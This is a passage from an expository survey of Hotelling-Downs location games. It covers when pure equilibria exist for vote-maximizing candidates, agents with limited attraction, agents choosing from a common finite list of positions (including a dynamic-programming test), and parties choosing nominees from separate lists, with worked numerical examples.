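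The four-agent equilibrium is still an equilibrium, because all four agents tie with a quarter of the vote each and any agent that moves falls behind another. Gary Cox studied such candidates in his 1987 article *Electoral Equilibrium under Alternative Voting Institutions*. With evenly spread voters and an even number $n$ of candidates, he found equilibria with pairs of candidates at $1/n$, $3/n$, $5/n$ and so on. He also proved that, for any distribution of voters, if an equilibrium exists, it has at least one candidate outside the middle half of the electorate.

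That second result turned out to apply in few cases. Osborne (1993) proved in Proposition 5 of *Candidate Positioning and Entry in a Political Competition* that with three or more plurality-maximizers there is no pure equilibrium for almost any single-peaked distribution. Cox had conjectured something similar. Here "single-peaked" means that the density of voters along the line rises to one maximum and then falls, and does not refer to an individual voter's preferences.

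The proof starts from rules that Cox had established for plurality-maximizers, and they are the same as before: pairs at both ends, at most two candidates per position, and equal votes on either side of a pair. Suppose first that all $n$ candidates tie with $1/n$ of the votes. Write $F(x)$ for the fraction of voters to the left of $x$, and $F^{-1}(p)$ for the point with a fraction $p$ to its left. The left-hand pair must stand at $F^{-1}(1/n)$ and its votes must end at $F^{-1}(2/n)$. Since that boundary is halfway to the next position, the next position has to be

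$$y_2 = 2F^{-1}(2/n) - F^{-1}(1/n).$$

If one candidate stands there, its votes must end at $F^{-1}(3/n)$, which determines the third position, and so on along the line. The positions are therefore all determined from the left, but the last one must also hold a balanced pair. They can meet this condition only if the distribution happens to have the right shape.

For instance, suppose there are four candidates and the density is a tent on the line from 0 to 1 with its peak at ½. The left pair stands at 0.354 and the formula puts the right pair at 0.646, where it is balanced, with equal votes from each side, because the tent is symmetric. If the peak shifts to 0.6, the left pair moves to 0.387 and the right pair to 0.708, but the right pair now gets 28.7% of all votes from its left and 21.3% from its right. One of its members can then win outright by moving slightly to the left. Almost any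 other change to the shape that breaks the symmetry also unbalances the right pair.

If somebody loses, the single peak ensures that at least one loser wants to move. Suppose the rightmost winner is on or beyond the peak (if every winner is to the left of the peak, the mirror image applies). Any candidate further right is a loser, and it can reduce its deficit by moving slightly left, where voters are denser, because it gains votes and takes some of them from its neighbour. If nobody is further right, the winners there form the end pair, and Osborne shows that the next position must be on the other side of the peak. The nearest loser in that direction then gains by moving towards the peak.

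The symmetric tent is one of the exceptions to "almost any", and there the two aims lead to different choices. With pairs at 0.354 and 0.646, a candidate that moves from the left pair to ½ raises its vote share from 25% to 27.1%. A vote-maximizer would therefore move, as the rule about peaks predicts. But its former partner would then have 36.4%, so a candidate that cares about its margin would stay.

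Suppose instead that candidates care only about whether they win, tie or lose, and that they cannot withdraw. Then even three candidates can have a pure equilibrium. For example, if voters are evenly spread and the candidates stand at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, their vote shares are 35%, 15% and 50%, so the third wins. The first can get at most about 40% by moving, but one of the others then has about 50%. The second does best just to the right of the winner, where it gets almost 40%, but the first then has about 45%. Neither loser can win or tie by moving alone, so neither has a reason to move.

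This equilibrium is fragile because it depends on two losing candidates having no better option. They would move if they cared at all about the size of their defeat, and they would leave the race if they could and preferred that to losing. Osborne obtained similar non-existence results for games in which candidates can stay out. He suspected that these games have equilibria in which candidates choose positions at random, but considered them too hard to calculate.

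### Changing how voters choose

In the standard model, voters choose the nearest agent, even if it is far away or only slightly closer than the next one. Feldman, Fiat and Obraztsova (2016) replaced both assumptions in *Variations on the Hotelling-Downs Model*. In their model, each agent attracts only voters within a distance $w/2$ of it, and a voter attracted to several agents picks one at random, even if another is closer. If voters are spread evenly and every agent has the same width $w$, a pure equilibrium exists for any number of agents and any width. This holds whether agents maximize their votes or only want to come first, with tied winners sharing the prize.

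Three agents again stand at ⅙, ½ and ⅚, each with a width of ⅓. Together they cover the whole line, and each gets a third of the voters. In the standard model, the left agent would now move inwards. Here, it stays where it is, because moving inwards by 0.1 would lose it the tenth of all voters at the end of the line and gain it only half of the tenth it would then share with the middle agent.

Shen and Wang (2016), in *Hotelling-Downs Model with Limited Attraction*, extended the result for vote-maximizers to any distribution of voters, and let the widths differ between agents. They proved it with a single quantity that rises whenever an agent improves its own position. If $c(x)$ agents attract the voters at $x$, and $f(x)$ is the density of voters there, the quantity is

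$$\Phi = \int_0^1 f(x)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{c(x)}\right)dx,$$

where the bracket is zero if nobody attracts the voters at $x$. Suppose an agent abandons a voter whom three agents attract. It loses a third of a vote, and the term ⅓ also drops out of the bracket. If it then covers a voter whom nobody else attracts, it gains a whole vote and the bracket gains 1. So when one agent moves, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's votes. $\Phi$ has a maximum, since it is continuous and can never exceed $1 + ½ + \dots + 1/n$. At the maximum no agent can gain votes by moving, because the move would raise $\Phi$ further.

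The same proof works in two or more dimensions, where the ordinary median result generally fails. It relies more on the random choice between acceptable agents than on the limited range. If voters chose the nearest acceptable agent, an agent's votes could still jump when it crossed a rival, and $\Phi$ would no longer track its votes.

The proof also fails when agents only want to win. Suppose half of the voters are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and the rest evenly between 0.4 and 1, and two agents with a width of 0.4 stand at 0.2 and 0.8. The first gets half of all voters and the second gets a third. If the second moves to 0.2, both get a quarter and tie. Because an agent may give up votes to avoid losing, the proof can't rely on a quantity that tracks votes. Shen and Wang still proved that a pure equilibrium exists under any distribution if all agents have the same width and either there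 are at most three of them or the width is at least half the line.

Winner-takes-all competition can leave some voters with nobody to vote for. Suppose voters are evenly spread, each agent has a width of 0.4, and one agent stands at 0.2 and two at 0.8. The first gets 40% and wins, the other two get 20% each, and nobody covers the voters between 0.4 and 0.6. One of the losers could move to the middle and get 30%, but it would still lose because the others would have 35% each. A vote-maximizer would make that move anyway. Feldman and colleagues found that with more than three vote-maximizers whose widths add up to over twice the length of the line, every equilibrium covers all the voters.

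Anshelevich and colleagues changed the voters' rule in the opposite direction, making a position more attractive when more candidates share it. They have shopping malls in mind, though they also mention large parties. Customers choose the location with the smallest distance divided by number of shops. If customers are evenly spread, an equilibrium exists for every number of shops, including three. For example, all three shops can be at ½, with a third of the customers each. A shop that moved to 0.51 would get just over 1% of the market, compared with almost half in the standard model, because nearly everyone would prefer the location with two shops. Its best move is to ¼ or ¾, where it would still get exactly a third.

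Babel, Milionis and Xue (2026), in *On the Geographic Incentives of Multiple Concurrent Proposers*, found a similar pull in blockchains, where computers compete to process transactions. All the computers gather in one place if users consider both how near a computer is and how quickly it can reach most of the others.

### Two candidates who will not move

Ronayne changed some of the candidates but not the voters. In his model, two idealists always run, at fixed positions $z_1 < z_2$, and any number of ordinary candidates may join them. The ordinary candidates maximize plurality, and prefer winning or tying to staying out, and staying out to losing. The distribution of voters has a single peak.

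He shows that without idealists, no equilibrium has more than two candidates. This is because a lone candidate at either end of the row always wants to move inwards, and a pair there is almost impossible to balance with the rest. An idealist at the end does not want to move inwards. For almost any single-peaked distribution, the idealists must be the two outermost candidates in equilibrium, and each must be alone at its position.

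If the distribution is also symmetric, the equilibrium has exactly one ordinary candidate. Call its position $y$, and let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the midpoints between it and the left and right idealists. For almost any such distribution, this is an equilibrium under the following conditions:

- The idealists get equal votes, so $F(m_0) = 1 - F(m_1)$.
- Each idealist gets less than a third, so $F(m_0) < ⅓$. Otherwise the ordinary candidate would not win.
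- If the left idealist is closer to the peak, $F(y) \geq 1 - 2F(m_0)$. If the right one is closer, $F(y) \leq 2F(m_0)$.

The last condition keeps newcomers out. A newcomer right beside the ordinary candidate can take nearly all of that candidate's votes on one side, so the condition requires the larger side to be no bigger than an idealist's vote share. The condition fails if the idealists are too extreme. Suppose voters follow a normal distribution and the idealists stand at the 5th and 95th percentiles. The ordinary candidate at the median gets 59%, but a second ordinary candidate could take the same position, and the two would tie for first with 29.5% each, since each idealist has only about 20.5%.

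With the idealists at the 20th and 85th percentiles, all the conditions hold. The ordinary candidate stands at the 46th percentile and wins with 36%, against 32% for each idealist. The candidate stands slightly off the median because at the median one idealist would get more votes than the other and the winner's margin would be smaller.

Two or more ordinary candidates can also coexist between the idealists, but only if the distribution is asymmetric. They must all tie for first place, since a loser would drop out. For almost any single-peaked distribution, no two of them share a position. Each has rivals on both sides and would lose voters to one by moving towards the other, so the ordinary candidates spread out across the electorate.

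## What happens when all candidates choose from the same list of positions?

Most proofs that three or more agents have no pure equilibrium rely on an agent being able to move slightly to one side of a rival. That move may be impossible if all agents must choose from the same list of positions, such as the vacant shops in a town. There may still be no pure equilibrium when there are few agents, but Núñez and Scarsini (2015) proved in *Competing over a finite number of locations* that one always exists when there are enough agents.

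### Many agents and a short list

In this model, each voter ranks the positions on the list, without ties, and votes for the highest-ranked one that any agent has taken. Every position is the favourite of some voters. The model does not use distances, so the positions could be points on a map or platforms covering several issues.

Two agents may have no equilibrium when voters can rank the positions in any order. Suppose a third of the voters rank the positions 1, 3, 2, another third rank them 3, 2, 1, and the rest rank them 2, 1, 3. Then two thirds of the voters prefer position 2 to 1, two thirds prefer 3 to 2, and two thirds prefer 1 to 3, so whichever position one agent takes, the other can take one that beats it. Voters on a line never produce these rankings, because each position is some group's last choice, and no voter on a line ranks the middle position last.

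When two agents on a line choose from the same list, there is always an equilibrium in which both take the position nearest the median. If two positions are equally near, both agents take the one that would get more votes against the other. Iimura and von Mouche (2021), in *Discrete Hotelling Pure Location Games*, studied two sellers whose customers may buy less the further they have to travel. They found a best-response potential, which assigns a number to each pair of positions so that, for any position one seller takes, the other's best responses are exactly the positions that maximize this number. A pair with the highest number is therefore an equilibrium.

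Let $m$ be the number of agents and $v_j$ the fraction of voters whose favourite is position $j$. The vote shares add up to 1, so at least one agent gets at most $1/m$. If position $j$ were empty, that agent could move there and get at least $v_j$. When $m$ is large enough that $1/m$ is below every $v_j$, this move would increase the agent's share, so no position is empty in an equilibrium.

When every position is occupied, all voters vote for their favourite, and each agent at position $i$ gets $v_i/k_i$. An agent that moves from $i$ to $j$ has to share with the $k_j$ agents already there. Provided somebody stays behind at $i$, the move does not pay if

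$$\frac{v_i}{k_i} \geq \frac{v_j}{k_j+1}.$$

This condition holds for every pair of positions if the agents arrive one at a time and each goes where it gets the most on arrival. The latest arrival picked the best position, and the other agents at the same position get as much as it does. Agents elsewhere still have no reason to move, because the arrival only made one of their alternatives worse. Many countries use the same arithmetic, known as the D'Hondt method, to allot parliamentary seats to parties.

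Suppose there are 14 voters on a line, two at position 1, three at position 2 and nine at position 3. If there are also 14 agents, they divide in the same way and each gets one vote. An agent that moved would get at most nine tenths of a vote.

The condition that another agent stays behind matters. Suppose the same voters have only seven agents to choose from, with one at position 1, one at position 2 and five at position 3. The agent at position 1 has two votes. By the formula, it would get 1.5 votes if it moved to position 2, but it would actually get 2.5, because position 2 would become the nearest occupied position for the two voters it left, and the two agents there would share five votes. In every other arrangement of seven agents, some agent also has a reason to move, so there is no pure equilibrium. A pure equilibrium does exist with six agents (two at position 2 and four at position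 3) and with eight (one at position 1, two at position 2 and five at position 3).

Núñez and Scarsini overlooked these freed voters when they worked out how many agents are enough, and their formula gives six in this example. Their general result still holds, but it requires more agents. In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) proved that a pure equilibrium exists whenever $m \geq 2/v$, where $v$ is the smallest of the $v_j$. With that many agents, every position can have at least two, so a single agent's move never frees any voters. In the example, the guarantee starts at 14 agents, which is more than necessary, as the case of eight agents shows. However, no smaller multiple of $1/v$ works for every list. If the three positions have 18, 19 and 363 voters, the guarantee starts at 45 agents, and there is no equilibrium with 40.

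The inequality also keeps $k_i/k_j$ close to $v_i/v_j$, so the agents spread over the list roughly in proportion to the voters' favourites. With 100 agents and the original 14 voters, positions 1, 2 and 3 have 14, 21 and 65 agents, and they are the favourites of 14.3%, 21.4% and 64.3% of the voters. Frongillo and colleagues show that the discrepancy shrinks at least as fast as $1/m$.

Agents can also match the distribution of voters by choosing positions at random. *Large Spatial Competition* (Núñez and Scarsini, 2017) studies equilibria in which every agent uses the same probabilities to pick a position. These equilibria exist for any number of agents, and the probabilities approach the voters' shares as that number grows. With few agents, the probabilities for popular positions are higher than the voters' shares. For example, suppose there are two positions, one preferred by 60% of voters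 and the other by 40%. A formula derived by Frongillo and colleagues gives each agent a 0.8 probability of choosing the popular position when there are three agents, and 0.602 when there are ten.

### A test for any number of agents

With fewer agents, an equilibrium may or may not exist, and the only way to know is to look for one. For agents on a line, Bhaskar and Pyne found a test that makes the search manageable. Suppose for now that all agents stand at different positions and can move only to free ones. They are in equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold:

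- **Neighbour condition:** no agent can get more votes at another position between its two neighbours. An outermost agent has a neighbour on one side only, and on the other side it can move as far as the end of the list.
- **Newcomer condition:** the lowest vote share is at least what one extra agent could get at any free position, if everybody else stayed put.

These conditions are sufficient. Suppose both hold. An agent gains nothing by moving between its neighbours. If it jumps over a neighbour, that neighbour separates its new position from its old one, so the place it left does not affect its votes. It therefore gets the same vote share as an extra agent would get there. By the newcomer condition, this is no more than the lowest vote share, and so no more than the agent had before moving.

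They are also necessary. In an equilibrium no move pays, so the neighbour condition holds automatically. If the newcomer condition failed, an extra agent could get more at some position than the agent with the lowest share has now. The agent with the lowest share could go there itself, and it would get at least as much as the extra agent, since its departure leaves one competitor fewer. It would gain by moving, so the arrangement was not an equilibrium. (This step needs the common list. If lists differ, the agent with the lowest share may be unable to go there.)

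Consider four positions, numbered 1 to 4, with one voter at each and two agents. If the agents stand at 2 and 3, each gets two votes. Either agent would get only 1.5 votes by moving to the nearer end, and an extra agent would get only one vote at either end, so 2 and 3 pass the test. If the agents stand at 1 and 4, each again gets two votes. An extra agent could get at most 1.5, so the newcomer condition holds. The neighbour condition fails because the agent at 1 would get 2.5 votes at position 2 and three at position 3.

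The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose three agents are at positions 4, 5 and 6 on a list of nine, with one voter at each position. No agent can get more votes by moving to another position between its neighbours, but the middle agent has only one vote, and an extra agent could get three at position 3.

If agents may share positions, an agent can again gain from the voters it frees by moving. Take five positions in a row with one voter at each and agents at 2, 3 and 4. The middle agent has one vote, and an extra agent could not get more than one anywhere, even by sharing. But if the middle agent moves to 2, the voter at 3 is halfway between the two occupied positions and gives half a vote to each. The two agents at 2 then split 2.5 votes, so the middle agent gets 1.25 instead of one.

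An agent that is alone at its position must therefore also have nothing to gain by joining a neighbour. An agent that shares its position frees no voters when it leaves, so the comparison with an extra agent covers all its moves. Bhaskar and Pyne discuss shared positions in an appendix. In the five-position example, allowing agents to share positions eliminates the only equilibrium and creates no new one.

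### How the algorithm finds an equilibrium

The test speeds up checking one arrangement, but twenty agents can take different positions on a list of 100 in about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways. Bhaskar and Pyne use dynamic programming, which builds a solution piece by piece and keeps only the information about earlier pieces that later ones need.

The lowest vote share is an obstacle to this because it depends on the whole arrangement. The algorithm therefore fixes a value $w$ in advance and searches for an arrangement that meets the neighbour condition, gives every agent at least $w$ votes, and would give an extra agent at most $w$. Any such arrangement passes the test, and any equilibrium meets these requirements when $w$ equals its lowest vote share.

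The remaining step is to choose which values of $w$ to try. If the list has $n$ positions, there are at most about $n$ choices for an agent's own position and for each of its two neighbours, so there are at most about $n^3$ possible vote shares. The exact number of combinations, including those where an agent has no neighbour on one or both sides, is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, which is 220 for a list of ten and 171,700 for a list of 100. This number does not depend on how many agents or voters there are.

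For each $w$, the algorithm places agents from left to right and fills in a table of yes-or-no answers. An entry covers a number of agents $k$ and two positions $p < q$. It is "yes" if $k$ agents can stand with the last two at $p$ and $q$ such that

- every agent to the left of $q$ has at least $w$ votes and no better position between its neighbours, and
- an extra agent to the left of $q$ could get at most $w$.

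The algorithm can't check the agent at $q$ until it places the next agent, because the votes at $q$ depend on that agent's position. Once it adds an agent at $r$, both neighbours of the agent at $q$ are fixed, and it can check the agent at $q$. It also checks that no extra agent between $q$ and $r$ would get more than $w$. If both checks succeed, it sets the entry for $k+1$ agents ending at $q$ and $r$ to "yes".

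None of these checks involves the agents to the left of $p$. There may be millions of ways to arrange them, but the algorithm only has to determine whether at least one works. If one does, the algorithm can store it alongside the "yes" to recover the full set of positions at the end.

In the example with four positions and two agents, let $w = 2$. The first agent cannot be at 4, because an extra agent at 3 would get three votes. The algorithm then tries each place for the second agent:

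| First agent | Second agent | Check on the first agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | fails, it has one vote |
| 1 | 3 | fails, it has 1.5 votes |
| 1 | 4 | fails, it would do better at 3 |
| 2 | 3 | passes |
| 2 | 4 | fails, it would do better at 3 |
| 3 | 4 | passes |

The second agent is the last one, so the algorithm can now check it too. If it is at 4 and its rival is at 3, it gets only one vote. If it is at 3 and its rival is at 2, it gets two votes. Moving from 3 to 4 would then give it 1.5 votes, whereas an extra agent added at 4 would get one. The algorithm therefore returns positions 2 and 3.

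For $m$ agents, the table has at most $mn^2$ entries, and each has at most $n$ possible extensions. Checking one value of $w$ therefore takes about $mn^3$ steps, if the algorithm first works out the most an agent can get between each pair of neighbours. Trying every value takes about $mn^6$ steps in this simple version. For 20 agents and 100 positions, that is about 20 trillion steps, over 20 million times fewer than the number of arrangements.

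The running time is polynomial because the sixth power, though high, is fixed. If agents can share positions, the table also has to record how many agents stand at each of the latest positions and include one more earlier position, because when an agent joins its neighbour, some of the voters it frees may go to their shared position. This raises the power, but the running time is still polynomial. If the algorithm finds no arrangement for any value of $w$, there is no pure equilibrium.

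### Voters at fixed points and agents anywhere

Suppose now that agents can stand anywhere on the line, while the voters are at a finite number of known points. We can no longer list all the possible positions and search through them, but this hardly matters when there are many agents. Let $v$ be the smallest fraction of voters at any of these points. Frongillo and colleagues show that if there are more than $1/v$ agents, then every pure equilibrium has an agent at each of these points and none anywhere else, because an agent elsewhere would get no votes. With fewer agents, the infinitely many positions between voters can matter.

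Bhaskar and Pyne reduce these to a finite number using reflections. An agent at $x$ and a rival at $2c - x$, the reflection of $x$ in $c$, are equally far from a voter at $c$. For an agent at 2.3 and a voter at 4, the reflection is at 5.7. A rival between 4 and 5.7 wins this voter, a rival beyond 5.7 loses it, and a rival exactly at 5.7 gets half a vote. So a rival can move a little without changing any votes, until it reaches a reflection or another agent.

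An equilibrium also has to rule out moves that agents have not made, and this is where reflections of reflections come in. Suppose an agent wants to stand between rivals at $p$ and $q$ and win all the voters from $c$ to $d$. It has to be to the left of $p$'s reflection in $c$ and to the right of $q$'s reflection in $d$. There is room for it only if

$$2d - q < 2c - p, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad q > p + 2(d-c).$$

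The right-hand side of the second inequality is the point obtained by reflecting $p$ in $c$ and then the result in $d$. Whether this move is possible therefore depends on which side of that point the rival at $q$ is on.

Rational positions are enough because, if the voters' positions are rational, we can choose the unit of length so that every voter is at a whole number. We then reflect each agent in all the whole numbers, reflect the resulting images in the same way, and so on. Every agent that is not at a whole number has one image in each interval between consecutive whole numbers. For example, an agent at 2.3 has images at 0.3, 1.7, 2.3, 3.7, 4.3, 5.7 and so on. Each interval is a mirror image of the next, so the order of the images in one interval determines their order in all the others.

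We now slide the images in one interval until they are evenly spaced, keeping their order, and make the mirrored change in every other interval. We stretch the rest of the line with them, so every point an agent could move to also shifts, but the whole numbers and the voters stay where they are. If one point was nearer to a voter than another before the change, it still is, because the points and their reflections are in the same order as before. Every possible move therefore wins the same votes as before, so an equilibrium remains an equilibrium.

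For example, agents at $\sqrt{2}$ and 3.2 have images at about 0.59 and 0.8 in the interval from 0 to 1. Sliding these images to ⅓ and ⅔ moves the agents to 1⅔ and 3⅓. Their midpoint shifts from 2.31 to 2.5 without passing a voter. In general, $m$ agents have at most $m$ different images inside an interval, so spacing them evenly gives fractions whose denominator is at most $m+1$.

So if any equilibrium exists, there is one with rational positions of this kind, and the algorithm can again search a finite list, trying each possible denominator in turn. When it tests possible moves, it must also include the points halfway between those on the list, because an agent's best position may lie strictly between two images.

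The length of the list depends on the length of the line, even when there are few voters. Two voters one unit apart are enough to produce images along the whole line, because reflecting a point in one and then the other shifts it by two units. With ten agents and a line 1,000 units long, the largest list has about 11,000 positions. If the line is 1,000 times longer, the list has about 11 million, although each voter's position takes only three more digits to write. Computer scientists call this kind of running time pseudo-polynomial because it grows as a fixed power of the numbers in the input but exponentially in their number of digits. Measuring the same voters' positions to one more decimal place can make the list ten times as long.

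## What happens when each party has its own list of possible nominees?

A common list suits shops that choose among the same vacant premises, but rival parties seldom choose among the same people, so Harrenstein and colleagues gave each party its own list. Their line has points numbered 0 to $k$, with any number of voters at each. Each party picks one nominee from its list to win as many votes as possible, and the other rules are unchanged. Two lists may share positions, since candidates of different parties can hold the same views.

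The model is mainly about primaries, though a firm choosing which of a few finished products to release faces the same choice. It simplifies primaries a good deal by treating each party as a single player that knows where every voter stands. In a real primary, many people vote, and some care more about a nominee's views than about how many votes the nominee will win. In the doctoral thesis *An Algorithmic Analysis of Deliberation and Representation in Collective Behaviour*, which includes the same model, Lisowski (2022) warns against using such results directly to predict how primaries will turn out.

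### Two parties that never settle

There may be no equilibrium even with two parties. Suppose there are nine voters, one at each point from 0 to 8. Party 1 can nominate a candidate at 1 or 7, and party 2 can nominate one at 2 or 6. The table gives party 1's votes first and party 2's second.

| | Party 2 nominates 2 | Party 2 nominates 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 nominates 1 | 2, 7 | 4, 5 |
| Party 1 nominates 7 | 4, 5 | 2, 7 |

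If the nominees are at 1 and 2, party 1 wins only the voters at 0 and 1. It does better with its candidate at 7, who wins the four voters from 5 to 8. Party 2 then replaces its nominee at 2 with the one at 6, which leaves party 1 with the voters at 7 and 8. Party 1 goes back to 1 and has four votes again, party 2 goes back to 2, and the cycle repeats. In each of the four combinations, one party gains by switching, so there is no pure equilibrium, although there is an equilibrium if the parties may choose at random.

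Party 1 wants the two nominees to be on opposite sides of the median at 4, and party 2 wants them on the same side. When they are on the same side, party 2's nominee is closer to the centre and wins all the voters there. So each party would like to choose its nominee after seeing the other's. Party 1 gets four votes if it nominates second and two if it nominates first.

The problem arises because the parties have separate lists, and party 1's list has no candidate at 2. If both parties could choose from all four positions, both could nominate a candidate at 2 and get 4.5 votes each, and neither would gain by switching.

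Party 2 wins a majority in every cell of the table, because both its candidates are nearer to the median than either of party 1's. If the parties cared only about winning, all four combinations would be equilibria, since neither party could change the winner by switching nominees. The cycle arises only because party 1 would rather lose by 5 to 4 than by 7 to 2, and party 2 would rather win by the larger margin. Caring about the margin makes sense where votes bring seats or public money, but less sense where the parties are competing only for a presidency.

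### Lists without gaps

Both lists in the example have a large gap in the middle. If a list has no gap, the party can nominate someone at every point between its leftmost and rightmost candidates. Harrenstein and colleagues proved that two parties with such lists always have an equilibrium, however the voters are distributed.

The proof relies on two facts about contests between two nominees. First, a party never loses votes by moving closer to its rival, as long as it does not reach or pass the rival. Second, a nominee gets at least half the votes if it stands at a median or between its rival and a median, because everyone at the median and beyond is nearer to that nominee.

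If both lists include a median, both parties can nominate someone at a median, and neither gains by switching, just as on an unrestricted line.

Suppose that one list does not include a median. Since it has no gaps, the whole list is on one side of the medians, say the left. Call this party A and let its rightmost candidate be at $a$. If party B has anyone to the right of $a$, then A nominates the candidate at $a$ and B nominates its first candidate to the right of $a$. A cannot gain by switching, because its other candidates are all further from the rival. B cannot gain by moving further right. If B also has candidates at $a$ or further left, then its nominee is at $a+1$, because its list has no gaps. B cannot gain by switching to one of those candidates, who would get at most half the votes, because its nominee is at a median or between $a$ and a median and so gets at least half.

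If B has no candidate to the right of $a$, then both lists are to the left of the medians. If their rightmost candidates are at the same point, each party nominates its own and they tie. Otherwise B's rightmost candidate is to the left of A's, and the argument above works with the parties swapped.

With the same nine voters, for example, let A have candidates at 0, 1 and 2, and let B have one at every point from 1 to 5. A nominates 2 and B nominates 3, and B wins by six votes to three. B's candidate at the median would get only 5.5 votes. In the earlier example, where one party had nominees only at 0 and 1, its unrestricted rival likewise did better at 2 than at the median.

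A gap in one of the two lists is enough to prevent an equilibrium. Suppose one party has candidates at 3, 4 and 5 and the other has them at 2 and 6. Against a nominee at 2, the first party does best with 3, which gets six votes. The second party then has three votes and can get four by switching to 6. The first party answers with 5, and the second goes back to 2. The candidate at 4 would get 5.5 votes against either rival, so the first party could win comfortably by leaving its nominee at the median. It always has something to gain, though, by moving next to its rival. (If both lists include a median, gaps do no harm, because that part of the proof does not use the assumption about gaps.)

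Whether gaps between the available positions are realistic depends on whether a politician is choosing a position or a party is choosing a nominee. In *Real Candidacy Games*, Sabato, Obraztsova and colleagues (2017) let each candidate take any position within an interval. For example, a job applicant can present the same research as more theoretical or more experimental, but only as far as the publications allow. In *Electoral equilibria with restricted strategies*, Samuelson (1984) studied candidates who inherit a position from previous political activity and must stay close to it. The equilibrium in that model need not be a tie, and incumbents appear to have an advantage over a series of elections. Intervals reasonably describe one politician who can shift a little. Harrenstein and colleagues consider them unsuitable for choosing a nominee, which seems right, since a party with a left-winger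 and a moderate may have nobody in between.

### A quick test for two parties

When the lists have gaps, there may be no equilibrium. Harrenstein and colleagues found a way to test whether one exists. The test runs in linear time, meaning that its running time grows in proportion to the length of the line. Trying every pair of nominees can take longer, since two lists of 1,000 candidates make a million pairs.

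The test starts from each party's most central candidates. If the median is a single point, these are the nearest candidate at or to the left of it and the nearest at or to the right of it, so each party has at most two. If the medians form an interval, the central candidates also include those inside the interval that are nearest to either end, so each party has at most four, or eight in all.

If the parties have any equilibrium, they have one in which at least one nominee is a central candidate. To see why, suppose two nominees are in equilibrium on opposite sides of the median, neither is central, and the left nominee has at least half the votes. If the right nominee's party switches to its central candidate on that side, the new nominee is closer to the rival and so gets at least as many votes as the old one. It can't get more, because the first pair was an equilibrium, so the vote shares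 stay the same.

The party on the left still has no reason to switch. It has at least half the votes, and it would get at most half by moving to the rival's position or beyond it. Moving closer to the rival doesn't help either, because the same move did not help when the rival was further away and there were more voters to win between them. The new pair is therefore an equilibrium too. A similar argument works when both nominees are on one side of the median.

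The test takes each central candidate in turn and finds the other party's best response. Because moving closer to the rival candidate never loses a party votes, one of three candidates must be a best response: the one at the same position, the nearest one to the left, or the nearest one to the right. The two candidates are in equilibrium if the central candidate is also a best response to that reply.

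Three replies are enough to find the highest vote share, but the test must also check any other candidates who get the same share. Suppose one voter is at 0, three are at 10 and two are at 15. Party 1 has candidates at 0 and 17, and party 2 has candidates at 11 and 15. The median is 10, so party 1's candidate at 0 is central. Party 2's nearest reply is 11, which gets five votes, but party 1 would then switch to 17 and get two votes instead of one. Party 2's candidate at 15 also gets five votes against 0, and party 1's best response to 15 is 0. The only equilibrium is therefore 0 for party 1 and 15 for party 2, and a test that checked only the nearest replies would miss it.

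Trying the tied replies adds little time to the test. The computer scans the line once in each direction and records, for every point, how many voters it has passed and where each party's nearest candidate is. It can then calculate any vote share or check any reply in a fixed number of steps.

### Why more parties do not help

When agents can stand anywhere on a line and voters are evenly spread, an equilibrium exists for four agents but not for three. When parties have separate lists, no number of parties from two upwards guarantees an equilibrium, even if voters are evenly spread. Harrenstein and colleagues constructed a counterexample for each number.

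The paper's example for three or more parties has one voter at each point from 0 to 20. Party 1 has candidates at 4 and 7, party 2 has candidates at 6 and 8, and every other party has a single candidate at 5. If party 1 nominates 4 and party 2 nominates 6, they get 5 and 15 votes. Party 1 does better by switching to 7, which gives it 14 votes and leaves party 2 with 1. Party 2 then switches to 8 and gets 13, leaving party 1 with 1.5. Party 1 returns to 4 and gets 5 again. Party 2 now has 14 votes but can get 15 by returning to 6, which restarts the cycle. Adding more parties at 5 doesn't change this, because they only share the votes that a single party there would get.

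There may be no equilibrium even when the winner is certain. In another example, there is one voter at each whole number from 0 to 100 and there are six parties. Three of them have one candidate each, at 70, 75 and 100. The party at 70 gets 72 or 73 of the 101 votes whatever the others do. Of the remaining three parties, A can nominate 73 or 89, and B and C can each nominate 88 or 90.

| A | B | C | Votes for A, B and C | Who switches |
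|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 88 | 88 | 2.5, 6.25, 6.25 | A to 89, for 6 votes |
| 89 | 88 | 88 | 6, 3.5, 3.5 | C to 90, for 5.5 votes |
| 89 | 88 | 90 | 1, 7, 5.5 | A to 73, for 2.5 votes |
| 73 | 88 | 90 | 2.5, 7.5, 6 | C to 88, for 6.25 votes |

After the last switch, the parties are back in the first row. If B and C both nominate 90, either gains by switching to 88, and swapping B and C gives the same cycle, so no combination is stable. The instability involves only parties that cannot win, so it matters for predicting the nominees but not the winner.

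### Parties that do not overlap

In the examples so far, parties can jump over each other. Real parties often have distinct ranges, with every candidate of one party to the left of every candidate of the next. Harrenstein and colleagues call this a sector structure. It has the same effect as Downs's ban on jumping over a rival, but it results from the parties' lists of possible nominees.

When the parties' ranges of positions do not overlap, the leftmost party can always nominate its rightmost candidate, because moving towards its only neighbour never loses it votes. The rightmost party can likewise nominate its leftmost candidate. With two parties, these choices form an equilibrium. With three, the middle party picks its best response to the other two, and neither of them has any reason to react. So an equilibrium always exists for two or three such parties, however the voters are distributed.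 *Computing Equilibrium Nominations in Presidential Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaźmierowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the same argument about the outer parties for a model in which parties only want to win.

If voters are evenly spread, the result holds for any number of parties. A party between two neighbours then gets the same number of votes with any of its candidates, because they are all in the same gap. In equilibrium, the two outer parties nominate their innermost candidates, the other parties can nominate any of their candidates, and no party gains by switching. With ten parties of five candidates each, this gives $5^8$, or 390,625, equilibria. The model therefore predicts only the nominees of the two outer parties.

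With four parties and unevenly spread voters, there may be no equilibrium. Harrenstein and colleagues give an example with 14 voters: five at point 11, six at 21 and three at 35. The outer parties have one candidate each, at 5 and 36. Between them are a centre-left party, which can nominate a candidate at 15 or 20, and a centre-right party, which can nominate one at 25 or 35. The table lists the centre-left party's votes first.

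| | Centre-right nominates 25 | Centre-right nominates 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre-left nominates 15 | 5, 6 | 11, 3 |
| Centre-left nominates 20 | 6, 0 | 6, 3 |

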